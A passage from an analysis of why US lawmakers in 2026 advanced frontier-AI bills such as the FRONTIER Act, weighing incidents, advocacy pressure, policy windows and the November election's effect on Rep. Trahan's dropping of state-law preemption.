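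Members labeled boosters did not necessarily oppose safety legislation. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, one of the 13, had signed the September letter urging House leaders to act.

The frontier bills do little to address the concerns of people who oppose data centres. For example, requiring a model to pass a hacking test would not lower electricity prices. The backlash against data centres could still have helped the bills indirectly, by electing Democrats or by making members of Congress less afraid of the AI industry's money.

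### What organised pressure changed

Organised pressure should leave more specific evidence, because sponsors would change the clauses that critics had attacked. The best example is Public Knowledge, which opposed the June draft, arguing that it would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. It supported the bill after the sponsors narrowed the override of state laws in July. Trahan said "we took their criticisms seriously and worked with them", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

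The incidents can hardly explain this change. In June, Trahan's office defended overriding California's law on training data summaries on the grounds that the law also applied to startups and open-source developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The July bill would probably have left that law in place. Neither the Fable 5 dispute nor the Hugging Face attack had any bearing on whether such summaries burden startups.

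Other groups also said the sponsors had listened. In *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said the bill incorporated much of its feedback, and Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the sponsors for taking feedback seriously. Trahan's office chose these statements, and both the groups and the sponsors had an interest in saying the feedback mattered. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to what remained of the override.

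The timing suggests that pressure worked, but so many groups had attacked the June clause that it is unclear whose pressure did. Similar wording doesn't settle the question either. In June, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. Jacobs drew the same contrast in November when she described her own proposal, but people have used those words in arguments about preemption for decades, so she may not have got them from Haworth.

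Pressure on Congress has a longer record of stopping federal preemption of state AI laws than of creating federal powers. Opponents defeated preemption twice in 2025, before the 2026 incidents, but no serious bill on frontier AI followed.

### Why prepared text needs an event

Advocates can write a good bill years before anyone in Congress wants it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policies often change when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together, moments he called policy windows. These windows may be short, so a group that starts drafting a bill after a disaster may be too late.

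The 2026 bills fit this account fairly well. Proposals for licensing and private regulators were already years old, and California had passed SB 53. Congress did little with any of these ideas until Mythos gave members a pressing reason to want a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan then had existing text to draw on, and Bullock found parts of their June draft "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

Mythos probably affected when Trahan and Obernolte acted, while earlier work by advocates and state lawmakers affected what they wrote. Trahan might not have joined Obernolte without Mythos. If SB 53 hadn't existed, they would have had to invent transparency rules, which could have taken months or produced much vaguer ones. Advocates also helped members interpret the events. In its September letter, for example, the coalition used the summer's incidents to argue for binding federal standards and for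 preserving state laws, although the incidents themselves didn't support any particular policy on preemption.

An alarming event and bills that were already written still weren't enough to get a vote. The ten House members told their leaders in September that bipartisan bills were ready, but the House went home early.

People can easily misjudge a policy window while it is open. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in July that the window for getting AI policy right "is closing", according to Capitol Releases. In October Hashim thought it felt "wide open". People will judge whether the window was open by whether Congress passes a law in 2027. The concept of a policy window is therefore more useful for explaining why preparation helps than for predicting when Congress will act.

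### Did the election settle the question of state laws?

A change of party control should make Democrats less willing to give Republicans concessions. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan dropped the override of stronger state laws. According to Bullock, she had strongly supported more oversight of AI before June and accepted broad preemption as a compromise with Obernolte. After the election, a House majority no longer depended on Republican votes. Trahan may have had the same opinion of preemption as before but less need to compromise on it.

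That explanation has limits. Trahan had already narrowed the override in July, when Republicans controlled both chambers. She still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and preemption might help her get them. The SAFE AI Act also has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and loyalty to her state is a more likely reason than a Democratic victory for her to defend state laws.

The July bill and the Senate's September draft both included the power to block models, so the election can't explain why such bills first appeared. But it may be why more Democrats now propose strong versions of that power. Adam Schiff introduced a licensing bill in December, when his party was about to gain control of the Senate's agenda.

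### What the record cannot distinguish

Legislators' statements best support the explanation that incidents changed their minds, but that may be partly because an incident is a respectable reason to give. A member who changed position because of a poll, a donor or an expected majority would still have good reason to cite the Hugging Face incident.

The causes also affected one another. Incidents may have made the public more worried, and advocates used the incidents and the polls to press lawmakers. From early autumn, Democrats looked increasingly likely to win, so some may have hardened their terms before the election. Nobody can know what Trahan would have proposed in November if Republicans had kept the House.

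Dated drafts of the FRONTIER Act from August to November would help explain why Trahan removed the override. If she removed it in August, the election result could not have been the cause, and pressure from groups or the summer's incidents would be more likely explanations. If she removed it only after 3 November, the new majority would look more important. Notes from her talks with Obernolte could show whether he refused to accept the change or she stopped needing his agreement.
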